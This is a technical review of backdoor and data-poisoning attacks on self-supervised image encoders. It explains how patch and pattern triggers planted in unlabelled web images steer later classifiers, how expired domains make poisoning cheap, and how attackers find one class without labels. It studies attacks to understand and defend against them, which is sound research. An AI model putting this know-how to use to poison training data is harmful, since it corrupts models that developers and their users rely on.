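# Data poisoning of contrastive and instance-discrimination learning in computer vision

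## How an encoder learns without labels, and what a poisoner can change

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Early work dealt with classifiers that learn from labelled images. Contrastive learning and its close relatives don't use labels. They train an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation), to produce nearly the same numbers for two altered copies of the same image. These methods suit images collected in bulk from the web, where anyone, including an attacker, can post them.

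Such an attack usually aims to plant a backdoor. The encoder works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, a classifier built on the encoder assigns that image to a class the attacker chooses. There are no labels to falsify, so how the attacker does this depends on how the encoder learns.

### One image, one class

A classifier trained on labelled images gives a picture of a leopard high scores for *jaguar* and *cheetah* and a low one for *bookcase*, although the labels don't indicate which animals look alike. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, inferred that this similarity comes from the images themselves, so they dropped the labels. They treated every image as its own class and trained a network to tell it from all the others, a task called instance discrimination.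 On ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, this means more than a million classes with one image each.

Later methods give each one-member class some variety by altering the picture at random. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR, which runs as follows:

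1. Take an image from the training set.
2. Make two random views of it. Each view is a crop from a random place, enlarged to full size and sometimes flipped, with distorted colours and some blur.
3. Run both views through the encoder to get two vectors.
4. Adjust the encoder so that these two vectors point in more nearly the same direction, and away from the vectors of other images.

Two views of one image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. Training uses no labels for what the images show, only whether two views came from the same image file.

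The choice of random alterations affects which features the network learns. When Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with only one kind of alteration, the network matched the pairs almost perfectly but still learned poor features. With cropping, they suspected that the network was using a shortcut. Two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours, so the network can pair them by colour and ignore the objects. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. Increasing the distortion from an eighth of its default strength to the default raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on SimCLR's features from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent, while the same change lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network from 77.0 to 75.7 per cent. A poisoner can exploit such shortcuts because the network can learn to rely on any feature that both views share and other pictures lack, even one unrelated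 to the subject of the picture, and an attacker can add such a feature to the pictures.

### The loss, with numbers

SimCLR and several other methods turn step 4 into a formula known as InfoNCE. The version that Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, give amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

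In the formula, $q$ is the representation of one view, $s^{+}$ is its similarity to the other view of the same image, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are its similarities to $K$ views of other images. Each similarity is the dot product of two representations. Since all representations have length 1, it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the developer sets; the smaller it is, the more a small difference in similarity affects the loss. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes the formula as the loss of a classifier that has to pick the positive for $q$ from a set of one positive and $K$ negatives.

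Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ and $q$ has similarity 0.9 with its partner and similarities 0.1 and −0.2 with two negatives. The three exponentials are $e^{4.5} \approx 90.0$, $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The partner's share of the total is 90.0/92.0, or about 0.98, and the loss is $-\log 0.98 \approx 0.02$. If the partner's similarity is only 0.5, the share falls to 0.86 and the loss rises to 0.15. If the partner's similarity stays at 0.9 but the first negative is a lookalike with similarity 0.8, the share falls to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.48. In this example, a lookalike among the negatives raises the loss more than a mediocre match with the partner does. Two training images that carry the same trigger may well be lookalikes in this sense.

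### Four ways to train

Most of the poisoning experiments use some of four methods, which differ mainly in what they do about negatives.

SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch, the group of images that the network processes at one time. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views, and for any positive pair the other $2(N-1)$ views serve as negatives. A batch of 8,192 images therefore gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. SimCLR computes the loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head. After training, the developer discards the head and keeps the encoder.

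Large batches need a lot of hardware. MoCo, by He and colleagues, avoids them by keeping a queue of representations from recent batches and using those as negatives. The queued vectors come from slightly older versions of the encoder, so they might not be comparable with new ones. MoCo therefore computes them with a second encoder, the momentum encoder, which changes slowly. After each step, its weights become 99.9 per cent of their old value plus 0.1 per cent of the main encoder's. MoCo v2, by Chen, Fan and colleagues, adds a projection head and blur augmentation like SimCLR's. With batches of 256, it reached 67.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while SimCLR reached 61.9 per cent with the same batch size and 66.6 per cent with batches of 8,192.

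BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), uses no negatives. It trains an "online" network to predict, from one view, the output of a "target" network on the other view. The loss is the squared distance between the two unit vectors, which equals 2 minus twice their similarity. A network that gave every image the same vector would have zero loss but be useless, an outcome known as collapse. Two features seem to prevent this. The online side has an extra prediction layer, and the target network is a slow-moving average of the online one, so the loss never adjusts the target directly. Grill and colleagues never saw training collapse in this set-up, but their explanation is a hypothesis.

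SimSiam, introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), is simpler still. It drops the moving average and uses one encoder for both views. Each half of the loss treats one view's vector as a constant and adjusts the network only through the other. Accuracy on ImageNet was 67.7 per cent with this step and 0.1 per cent, equivalent to guessing, without it. Chen and He call the method "SimCLR without negative pairs".

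BYOL and SimSiam do not strictly discriminate between instances, since nothing in their losses pushes two images apart. They still belong with SimCLR and MoCo v2, as Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) classify them in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, because all four train an encoder to match two views of the same image. The attack literature often calls all four "contrastive", although only SimCLR and MoCo v2 use a contrastive loss. The four methods are now old. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trace the development of their own much larger encoder from instance classification through these methods to later additions such as filling in masked parts of an image. But researchers still test attacks on the four older methods, and a 2026 comparison of attacks uses exactly these.

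### Alignment, uniformity and the linear probe

What sort of encoder does this training produce? Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, answer with two properties. Vectors of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere (in, say, 128 dimensions). Alignment means that the two views of an image land close together on it. Uniformity means that the vectors of the whole dataset spread evenly over the surface. They measure the two as

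$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x')\|^{2}}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $y$ are a positive pair, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the data, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. Lower is better for both. They then prove that as the number of negatives grows without limit, InfoNCE (less a constant that depends only on that number) splits into two terms. Perfect alignment, and nothing else, minimises one term. Perfect uniformity minimises the other, wherever the data allow it. On a finite dataset no encoder can have both, because perfect alignment puts all the views of an image on a single point, and finitely many points cannot fill a sphere. Real encoders strike a compromise.

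BYOL and SimSiam have no loss term for uniformity, but Chen and He found that the spread of SimSiam's outputs was close to that of evenly scattered vectors.

Neither property is defined in terms of classes. Pictures of dogs end up near each other only because similar pictures tend to get similar vectors. When dog pictures cluster this way, they occupy a cap on the sphere that a plane can separate from the rest, so a linear classifier is enough to read classes out of a good encoder. In the standard test, the linear probe, researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its output with labelled images, and report the accuracy on test images. Saha and colleagues use only 1 or 10 per cent of the labels for this step, and ensure that the labelled images are clean and distinct from the poisoned ones. If the trigger then causes the probe to misclassify images, the fault must come from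 the encoder.

However, a probe can miss harm to the representations if its particular task does not expose it. In the MoCo v2 experiments, one variant scored 2.8 points below another on the linear probe but slightly above it when the encoder was used in an object detector. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) similarly criticizes the poisoning literature for judging damage mostly by later classification or detection.

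### What the attacker controls

The attacker in these studies works through data alone. In the set-up of Saha and colleagues, the attacker releases poisoned images on the web and waits for a data-collection script to pick some of them up. The attacker has no part in the training and doesn't need to know the network's design or settings. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in encoders, assumes the poisoner knows only that the developer uses self-supervised learning, the wider family of label-free methods. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, also require the attacker to have a few images of the target class (the class into which triggered images should fall) that resemble the training data. The attacker must therefore know what some of the pictures show even though the dataset has no labels, which is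 easy for classes such as dogs or trucks.

Two related kinds of attack assume an attacker who can change more than the images. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate poisoning by data alone from attacks such as BadEncoder, in which the attacker controls the encoder's training and can rewrite the loss. They also set aside encoders that learn from captioned images, which *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tests, because an attacker who can edit a caption can falsify something close to a label.

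Within data poisoning, the attacker may want quite different things:

- **A backdoor** makes any image with the trigger fall into the target class and leaves other images alone.
- **Single-input poisoning** needs no trigger. The attacker picks a particular image in advance and arranges for the later classifier to get that image wrong. PoisonedEncoder, one of the attacks that Dai and colleagues examine, pastes the chosen image next to a picture from the target class and adds the result to the training set.
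- **Availability poisoning** aims to ruin the encoder for everyone, through slight changes to most or all of the training images.

In supervised training, the attacker must also decide whether to change the labels. Dirty-label poisoning puts the trigger on images of any class and mislabels them as the target class. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so the attacker must use images that belong to the target class. An attacker poisoning an unlabelled dataset is in much the same position as a clean-label attacker, and Li and colleagues note that backdoor attacks on contrastive learning often put the trigger only on target-class images.

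### Datasets and measures

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image 32 pixels square, and 50,000 are for training. ImageNet-100 is a set of 100 classes from ImageNet, and its size varies between versions. Saha and colleagues poisoned half of one class, about 650 images or 0.5 per cent of the dataset, so their version has around 130,000 images. The version Li and colleagues use has 500 training images per class, or 50,000 in all.

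The difference matters when interpreting a poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker supplied or altered. One per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, a tenth of a class. One per cent of the smaller ImageNet-100 is also 500 images, but that is a whole class. If the attacker alters only target-class images, a low rate can leave the encoder with few or no clean examples of that class.

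Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the probe classifies correctly. A backdoor should leave it unchanged to avoid being noticed, whereas the more it falls, the better availability poisoning has worked. Attack success rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger that the probe assigns to the target class. Even a useless trigger scores about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 1 per cent on ImageNet-100, which has 100, because some images land in the target class by chance. Saha and colleagues instead count the images from other classes that the probe wrongly assigns to the target class. Their test set has 4,950 images from other classes, so 495 false positives would correspond to a success rate of 10 per cent.

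### Nobody looks at the pictures

Saha and colleagues point out that searching an unlabelled dataset for poison by eye takes about as much work as labelling it. Avoiding that work is a large part of the reason for training without labels. They were sure that nobody had inspected the billion Instagram images used to train the encoder SEER. A later encoder, DINOv3, learned from 1,689 million images chosen from a pool of roughly 17 billion, according to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026). At one second per image, one person would need more than fifty years of continuous viewing to inspect the chosen images.

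Software chooses the training images. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the method used for DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. An existing encoder compares web images with a trusted set that includes ImageNet, and the pipeline removes near-duplicates and keeps the web images that resemble the trusted ones. This should catch a poisoner who floods the web with copies of one picture, but it will probably miss a new photograph of a dog with a small patch in the corner, because the image still looks like a dog.

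Getting pictures into a dataset can be cheap. Many large datasets are lists of web links, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures from those links. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale. For 60 US dollars, they could have replaced 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. For 1,000 dollars, they could have replaced between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets. Someone who buys a domain controls only the pictures, not the captions, but that is enough to poison unlabelled training. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time, and after their warning six of the ten datasets added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. These checks do not catch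 pictures that were already poisoned when the dataset was first collected.

At those prices, an attacker would still poison a smaller share of the data than most backdoor experiments do. The experiments commonly poison 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training set, and half a per cent of LAION-400M is two million pictures. Sixty dollars buys about 40,000. The attacker's prospects are better if success depends on the poisoned share of the target class rather than of the whole dataset, because 40,000 pictures would outnumber the clean examples in any class smaller than that.

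## How a trigger comes to stand for a class when no image is labelled

In supervised poisoning, the label ties the trigger to a class. If an attacker pastes a patch onto pictures labelled *dog*, training rewards the network for answering *dog* whenever the patch is there. Unlabelled training offers no such reward. Yet Saha and colleagues found that pasting a patch onto unlabelled photographs of one class made a later classifier mistake other things for that class. They explain this in three steps:

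1. The patch has a fixed design and looks much the same in both views of a poisoned image. By learning to detect it, the encoder can match the two views easily, which lowers the loss.
2. The patch appears only on images of the target class, so the encoder learns it as part of the setting in which that class occurs, much as it might learn that boats come with water.
3. The encoder therefore places the patch with the class. At test time, an image with the patch lands there too, whatever else it shows.

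An encoder could detect the patch and still place patched images in a separate region, far from clean images of the class. Experiments are needed to check whether the two groups overlap (their entanglement).

### A patch on half of one class

Each trigger was a random 4 by 4 grid of coloured squares, enlarged and smoothed into a patch 50 pixels wide, which covers about 5 per cent of an image. Saha and colleagues pasted one patch at random positions on half the images of one ImageNet-100 class, or 0.5 per cent of the dataset. They trained an encoder on this dataset, fitted a linear probe with 1 per cent of the labels, and then pasted the patch onto the test images. They repeated this for ten pairs of class and trigger, with classes including Rottweilers and gas masks, and trained encoders on clean data for comparison.

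Three of the methods, BYOL, MoCo v2 and MSF, match views. MSF is a successor to BYOL that also pulls an image towards the nearest neighbours of its other view. Two older methods use different tasks. Jigsaw cuts an image into tiles and trains the network to work out their order, and RotNet rotates an image and trains the network to identify the angle. The table gives the average number of false positives among the 4,950 patched test images from other classes.

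| Method | Probe accuracy on ordinary images, poisoned encoder | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |

Poisoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary images for any of the view-matching methods, but the backdoor was unreliable. Even with BYOL, the patch caused only 29 per cent of the images to be classified as the target class, and with MoCo v2 only 9 per cent. Results also varied widely between pairs of target class and trigger, with BYOL producing 3,682 false positives for gas masks and 289 for vacuum cleaners. Since each class had its own trigger, the difference could come from the class, the patch or both.

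Average false positives rose when the probe learned from more clean labels. With 10 per cent of the labels instead of 1 per cent, they reached 1,872 for BYOL, 1,491 for MSF and 606 for MoCo v2. This is presumably because a better probe locates the target class's region of feature space more accurately, and the patched images are in that region.

Other groups have had mixed results with the attack. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, whose team included two of the original researchers, reran it on ImageNet-100 in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) and got success rates of 42 per cent with BYOL and 14 per cent with MoCo v2. Dai and colleagues, who had no part in the original work, measured success rates between 13 and 39 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, and barely above chance on ImageNet-100.

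### Methods that do not match views

If view matching creates the backdoor, Jigsaw and RotNet should resist it, and they did. However, both were poor encoders, with a third to two-fifths of the accuracy of the others, and may not have grouped the target class well enough for a patch to stand for it. Tejankar and colleagues report results that support this second explanation. They tested a BYOL encoder at intervals during training on data that included poisoned images of Rottweilers. After 20 passes through the data, its accuracy was 27 per cent and the patch caused only 73 false positives, about as many as with Jigsaw or RotNet. After 60 passes, its accuracy was 53 per cent and the patch caused 3,145 false positives.

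Still, low accuracy is probably not the whole reason. With 10 per cent of the labels, the poisoned Jigsaw and RotNet encoders reached 35 and 41 per cent accuracy, but false positives stayed at 46 and 32.

The poisoned RotNet encoder also scored lower on patched images than a clean one did (26.6 against 34.6 per cent), even though the patch moved hardly any of them into the target class. A likely reason is that the attacker pastes the patch upright, so once RotNet has turned the picture, the patch reveals the angle of rotation. Training then rewards the network for detecting the patch but not for associating it with dogs. If this is right, detecting the trigger isn't enough for a backdoor, which also depends on how the training task uses the trigger.

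A fairer comparison is with the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which hides most of an image and learns to fill in the missing parts. It classified about 64 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and poisoning raised its false positives only from 13 to 82. But MAE performs badly with a linear probe when labels are few, so Saha and colleagues instead fine-tuned it, training the whole network further on clean labelled images. That step could have erased a backdoor. MAE also used a transformer, a different kind of network from the one in the other experiments.

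Tejankar and colleagues later ran much of the missing comparison. They trained MoCo-v3, a newer version of MoCo, on poisoned data, using the same kind of transformer. It produced 1,709 false positives with a linear probe and 686 with fine-tuning. A fine-tuned MAE produced 98, averaged over four of the ten classes. Fine-tuning therefore cut MoCo-v3's false positives by more than half, but still left it with several times as many as MAE.

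MAE can still be backdoored. Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, tried the same attack on MAE encoders. One patch per image raised the success rate over a clean encoder by only 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 13.8 points on STL-10, another ten-class dataset. Nine copies of the patch on each image raised the success rate to 98.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 97.7 per cent on STL-10. Shen and colleagues suggest that MAE's masking, which hides 75 per cent of an image, often hides a single patch. A backdoor can therefore form without view matching, as long as the trigger reaches the network often enough alongside the class. View matching makes the attack much easier, because one small patch per image is enough.

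### The patch has to be in both views

View matching might also create the link by tying the patch to dogs directly. Random cropping sometimes includes the patch in only one of the two views, and the loss then pulls a view of a dog with the patch towards a view of a dog without it.

Saha and colleagues tested this on MoCo v2 by putting the patch into only one of the two views of each poisoned image. Average false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 of a clean encoder. In case the encoder had simply not learned what the patch looked like, they also trained it to recognise the patch by putting it into both views of some images from random classes, another 0.5 per cent of the data. The average was similar, at 47.

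This fits the first step of their explanation. Alignment trains the encoder to ignore differences between views, such as a change of colour or a patch that appears in only one of them. A patch that appears in both views helps the encoder match them.

The experiment covers only patches pasted onto ordinary pictures of the target class. One-view learning may well matter in CorruptEncoder, a later attack that Dai and colleagues describe. The attack places the trigger and the object in separate parts of a composite image so that one view can contain the trigger and the other the object.

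### The patch has to stay with one class

If a patch comes to stand for a class because the two appear together, a patch spread over all classes should stand for none of them. Saha and colleagues put the patch on 5 per cent of the training images, chosen at random. MoCo v2 classified 41.7 per cent of patched test images correctly, compared with 46.6 per cent for a clean encoder. Most of the drop came from one of the five triggers they tried, which lowered accuracy by 16 points, while the other four lowered it by about 2 points on average.

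The paper describes the loss of accuracy from poisoning random classes as much smaller than the loss from the targeted attack. That is true of the strongest targeted attack, which poisoned every image of the target class and cut accuracy on patched images to 31.8 per cent. It isn't true of the main targeted experiment, where accuracy fell from 47.0 to 42.5 per cent, almost the same drop as with random classes. Concentrating the patch on one class thus did about the same damage with a tenth as many poisoned images, and it also directed the errors to a class the attacker chose.

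### A neighbourhood rather than a class

On the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, Saha and colleagues put the patch on every Rottweiler image, 0.1 per cent of the data. With MoCo v2, false positives for *Rottweiler* rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2 per cent of the test images from other classes. The patch also sent images to similar classes. The five classes that gained the most were all dog breeds: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler.

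This is to be expected from an encoder trained without class names. The patch moves an image's representation to a region of the sphere, and the probe, trained later, assigns that region to a class. ImageNet-100 has fewer similar classes to share the errors. In a two-dimensional plot of representations from a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder, patched images of all kinds gathered beside the clean images of the target class, whereas a clean encoder scattered them. Such plots distort distances, but this one agrees with the counts.

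An attacker can use this spread by poisoning a small share of the images in each of several related classes. In a further experiment, Saha and colleagues put the same trigger on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from tabbies to jaguars. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538.

### How many pictures it takes

Saha and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on ImageNet-100, using MoCo v2:

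- At 1 per cent, which is every image of the target class, the patch caused 1,683 false positives, or 34 per cent of the images from other classes.
- At 0.5 per cent it caused 461, so halving the poison removed nearly three-quarters of the effect.
- The effect went on shrinking at 0.2 and 0.1 per cent.
- At 0.05 per cent, about 65 pictures, the poisoned encoder was hardly distinguishable from a clean one.

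These figures don't settle whether an attacker who can poison only a tiny share of a web-scale dataset would succeed. The number of poisoned pictures, their share of the dataset and their share of the class all fell together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Saha and colleagues suspect that a few hundred pictures might be enough even in a much larger dataset. The Rottweiler experiment on the full ImageNet hints that poisoning a small share of the dataset can work, but there the attacker had poisoned the entire class. An attacker on the web will rarely manage that for a common subject such as dogs, though it is more realistic for a rare one.

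### Finding one class among unlabelled pictures

For this to work, the attacker must be able to put the patch on pictures of a single class. People who post their own pictures can do this easily, even for a class that the rest of the dataset lacks. Tejankar and colleagues patched 700 pictures of one dish from Food101, a dataset of 101 dishes, and added them to ImageNet-100. They trained a BYOL encoder on the mixture and built a dish classifier on top of it. On average across four dishes tested this way, the classifier assigned 3,127 of 5,000 patched pictures of other food to the poisoned dish.

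The task is harder for someone who wants to pass on a poisoned copy of a dataset that others built. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of half a million electron-microscope images of cells, which an outsider would not know how to sort.

To find images of the same class without labels, Wang and colleagues have the attacker run the dataset through an encoder trained without labels and look for a compact group of representations. They tried two ways of finding such a group. The first divides the representations into clusters with a standard algorithm and poisons images from a single cluster. It works well on some runs, but on others the chosen cluster is nearly as mixed as a random sample. The second, contrastive selection, looks for a set of images that are very similar to one another and clearly less similar to the nearest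 images outside the set.

They then put a patch on the chosen images, trained SimCLR on the result, and measured the "purity" of each chosen set, the share of its images that came from its most common class. They always poisoned 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 or 0.6 per cent of ImageNet-100, equal in number to 60 per cent of one class in either dataset.

| How the attacker chose the images | CIFAR-10: purity | CIFAR-10: success rate | ImageNet-100: purity | ImageNet-100: success rate |
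|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11% | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Contrast with outsiders only | 63% | 39% | 44% | 3% |
| Similarity within the set only | 98% | 82% | 39% | 2% |
| Clustering | 87% | 99% | 94% | 40% |
| Contrastive selection | 90% | 88% | 99.7% | 74% |
| True labels, same class as contrastive selection | 100% | 95% | 100% | 75% |

These results are also the best test of whether the patch must stay with one class. On ImageNet-100, sets of patched images with about 40 per cent from one class produced almost no backdoor, while sets drawn almost entirely from one class produced a strong one. Some of this failure may be because a mixed set also puts the patch on fewer images of its most common class.

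On CIFAR-10, the set chosen by similarity alone was purer than the one from clustering but worked less well, so purity doesn't fully explain an attack's success. The choice of class seems to matter too. When Wang and colleagues used true labels on ImageNet-100 to poison the class that clustering had picked, the success rate was 54 per cent, against 75 per cent for the class that contrastive selection had picked. Contrastive selection may therefore have the side benefit of finding classes that are easy to poison.

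Wang and colleagues put the gap between contrastive selection and true labels at less than one percentage point. That holds on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was seven points. Either way, an attacker loses little by having no labels. The results with true labels also show, independently, that the original kind of attack can succeed on ImageNet-100, where Dai and colleagues found almost no success. Whether it works may depend on details of the patch or the training.

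The attacker gives up the choice of target. The method poisons whichever class forms the most convenient group, and Wang and colleagues calculate the success rate for whichever class then attracts the most patched images. With ordinary photographs this is a small obstacle, because the attacker can look at a few pictures in a group to see what they show, and move on to another group if they want a different target. With images of cells, the attacker could cause errors but would not know which ones.

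### No labels at any stage

All these experiments include a step that trains a classifier with labels. Deep contrastive clustering skips this step. Its network sorts the images into a fixed number of groups and trains on two losses. One is a contrastive loss on pairs of views. The other compares the groups across the two sets of views, since the network should assign the same images to a group from either set.

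*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* argues that an attacker can exploit both the contrastive loss and the clustering loss. A patch that survives in both views of an image makes them easier to match, which lowers the contrastive loss. Patched images then get similar representations and fall into the same cluster from either view, which also lowers the clustering loss and makes the grouping more stable.

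In the main experiments, each class had its own patch during training, and the test images carried the patch of a different class. With 10 per cent of the images poisoned, the network's accuracy fell from 88.4 to 73.3 per cent on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and from 76.5 to 10.4 per cent on STL-10, which is about chance. The same patches lowered a clean network's accuracy by at most half a point, so the poisoned training caused the drop. The accuracy of three other clustering networks fell by between 20 and 61 points on ImageNet-10. When only one class carried a patch in training, adding that patch to images of other classes lowered accuracy from 89.3 to 80.5 per cent.

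These attacks used far more poison than the targeted attacks of Saha and colleagues. The lowest rate was 5 per cent, ten times the rate in Saha and colleagues' main ImageNet-100 experiment. At 5 per cent, accuracy fell by only 2 points on ImageNet-10 but was already down to chance on STL-10.

The attack also depends on labels more than *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* suggests. Its threat model gives the attacker no labels, but the experiments used the true classes to decide which image got which patch. Contrastive selection might make that choice without labels, but the experiments do not test it. They also do not count how many patched images joined the group that matched their patch. Accuracy would fall in the same way if the images had scattered, so the results are good evidence that a patch can disrupt the groups without any labels, but weaker evidence that it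 pulls images into a particular group.

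## Why the trigger and the class end up in the same place

The experiments with patches show that an encoder tends to merge a trigger with the class it appears on. Li, Pang and colleagues try to derive this from the loss in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Their attack, CTRL, replaces the patch with a faint repeating pattern spread over the whole picture. As in the patch attack, only pictures of the target class carry the trigger.

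### A picture as a mixture

Let $x$ be a clean picture of the target class, say a dog, and let $r$ be the trigger. The calculation starts from the assumption that the encoder $f$ represents the poisoned picture $x_*$ as a weighted average of the two:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Training compares two views of the poisoned picture. With a plus sign marking the second view, their similarity multiplies out to

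$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

The clean term compares the dog with itself, and the trigger term compares the trigger with itself. The two cross terms, in square brackets, compare the dog with the trigger. Suppose the encoder matches each with itself perfectly, so that $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$ and $f(r)\cdot f(r^+)$ both equal 1.

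| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the clean term | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the trigger term | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the two cross terms together | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the views if dog and trigger are perpendicular | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Dog–trigger similarity needed for the views to reach 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The encoder can now raise the similarity of the views only through the cross terms, by turning the trigger's vector and the dog's vector towards each other. Each poisoned picture pulls the trigger's vector towards the object it shows. These pulls add up to a pull towards the whole class when all the pictures show dogs, but they point in different directions and largely cancel when the pictures show random classes. This fits the finding that the trigger has to be added to pictures of only one class.

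### A guarantee that rises and falls

The attacker wants a picture of something else, say a cat $\tilde{x}$, to land among the dogs once it has the trigger. Suppose training has brought the similarity of any two views of a picture to at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The expansion above then implies that the similarity of dog and trigger is at least $1 - \varepsilon/(2\alpha(1-\alpha))$. The cat with the trigger, $\tilde{x}_*$, is a mixture too. If representations spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, a cat and a dog are perpendicular on average, so the cat's share of the mixture adds nothing to its similarity with dogs. The trigger's share remains:

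$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(\tilde{x}_*)\cdot f(x)] \;\ge\; \alpha\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right) = \alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

This is the lower bound that Li and colleagues state as a theorem. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it gives:

| α | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

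The bound peaks at about 0.55, when $\alpha$ is 0.78. A weak trigger contributes too little to the cat's representation. When the trigger is very strong, the poisoned dog is nearly all trigger, so its two views match whether or not the trigger resembles a dog.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on similarity, and the true similarity can stay high while that bound drops. This doesn't support Li and colleagues' stronger conclusion that entanglement itself must rise and then fall. With perfect alignment ($\varepsilon = 0$), the bound is $\alpha$, which never falls. Finding out whether a trigger can be too strong therefore requires experiments.

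### What the derivation takes for granted

Linear mixing is the most doubtful assumption. Li and colleagues note that it holds only approximately, and only for some encoders. It also conflicts with the loss, which compares vectors of length 1, because a weighted average of two perpendicular unit vectors is shorter than that. At $\alpha = 0.3$ its length is 0.76, and the 0.58 in the first table is the square of this number. Once the average is rescaled to length 1, the two views have a similarity of exactly 1 while dog and trigger are still perpendicular, and the pull vanishes. An average of two unit vectors has length 1 only if the two are identical, so the calculation assumes much of its conclusion.

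A weaker pull remains if the two views contain different amounts of trigger. If the trigger's weight is 0.3 in one view and 0.5 in the other, the rescaled views have a similarity of 0.93 when the dog and trigger directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. Cropping and recolouring routinely cause such differences. But the encoder can also close the gap by giving the trigger less weight. This may explain why the backdoor almost disappeared when Saha and colleagues put the patch into only one view.

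The derivation also requires that augmentation leave the trigger intact. CTRL's pattern survives cropping and colour changes well, but Li and colleagues did not include blur in their augmentations. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added blur, and CTRL's success rate on ImageNet-100 fell from 36 to 1 per cent.

Finally, the proof uses uniformity only to remove the cat from the calculation. In real training, uniformity also pushes poisoned pictures away from each other and from clean dogs, an effect the bound leaves out. The bound also can't explain why results differ so much between methods. Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 97.9 per cent for CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but only chance level with MoCo v2.

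### Counting neighbours

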